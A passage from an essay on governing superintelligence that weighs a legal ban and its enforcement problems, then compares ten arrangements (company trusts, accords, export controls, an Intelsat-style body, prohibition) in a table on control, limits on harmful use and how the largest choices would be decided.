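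The case for prohibition is stronger if the pessimists in the earlier sections are right that hardly anyone can be trusted with a superintelligence and that neither laws nor trustees would reliably restrain its controller. In that case, the only safe option may be for no one to have one. A temporary ban would also lose very little on the cosmic scale, though people alive now could lose much more.

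Legislatures would vote for a ban on superintelligence, and treaties would have to extend it to other countries. Nobody would profit from superintelligence itself, but the owners of today's best models might profit from the ban because their models would never have to compete with a better one.

Enforcement is the main difficulty, and it gets harder with time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but someone could hide 400 in a warehouse. The ban would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms too, or inspectors would have to search far more places each year. If enforcement failed, the first to control a superintelligence would be whoever was most willing to break the law.

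A permanent ban also settles one of the largest choices, because it rules out ever using superintelligence, however wise people become. Congress could repeal an American statute, but a treaty with a powerful inspectorate might be much harder to undo. The conditional version keeps the choice open, but leads to an argument about who judges whether scientists agree.

### How they compare

The table covers three points about each arrangement. The last column concerns choices such as how to divide the galaxies, which minds to create and whether to hand control to AI.

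| Arrangement | Does it decide who controls? | Does it limit harmful use? | Does it say how the largest choices will be made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Foundation | Yes, through the company's board | Partly, since it can halt a release | No, beyond a broad mission |
| Anthropic's Trust and founders | Yes, through votes and board seats | Partly, if directors act | No, beyond a broad mission |
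| White House Accord | No | Partly, and voluntarily | No |
| Paris Call | No | Partly, and voluntarily | No |
| Export-control directive | Only who may use two models | Yes, for a few weeks | No |
| Amodei's proposals | No | Yes, if they became law | No |
| Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's desiderata | No | They ask for it | Partly, with standards but no procedure |
| Open Global Investment | Yes, shareholders and the host state | Through the host state's laws | Only by ordinary company votes |
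| An Intelsat for AI | Yes, member states | Yes, if enough members object | Partly, by weighted votes under rules they later renegotiate |
| Prohibition | Yes, nobody | Yes, while it holds | It forbids or postpones some of them |

None of the ten fully answers the last question. Among the four that were in use or under way by December 2026, the only attempts at an answer are OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of purpose.

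The Intelsat design comes closest because it has a voting rule and a date for reconsidering the rules. But its voters would be governments that joined to share costs and income. A rule that works for choosing a satellite contractor may work badly for deciding which minds should exist, especially when those minds have no vote.

Companies and governments have some reason to leave that column empty. An executive who published a plan for the galaxies would look mad or dangerous, and a treaty that settled such questions now might make today's mistakes permanent. Without choosing an outcome, they could agree on who will meet, when, and which irreversible acts must wait until then. MacAskill's proposed constitutional convention would do this, but no government has agreed to hold one.
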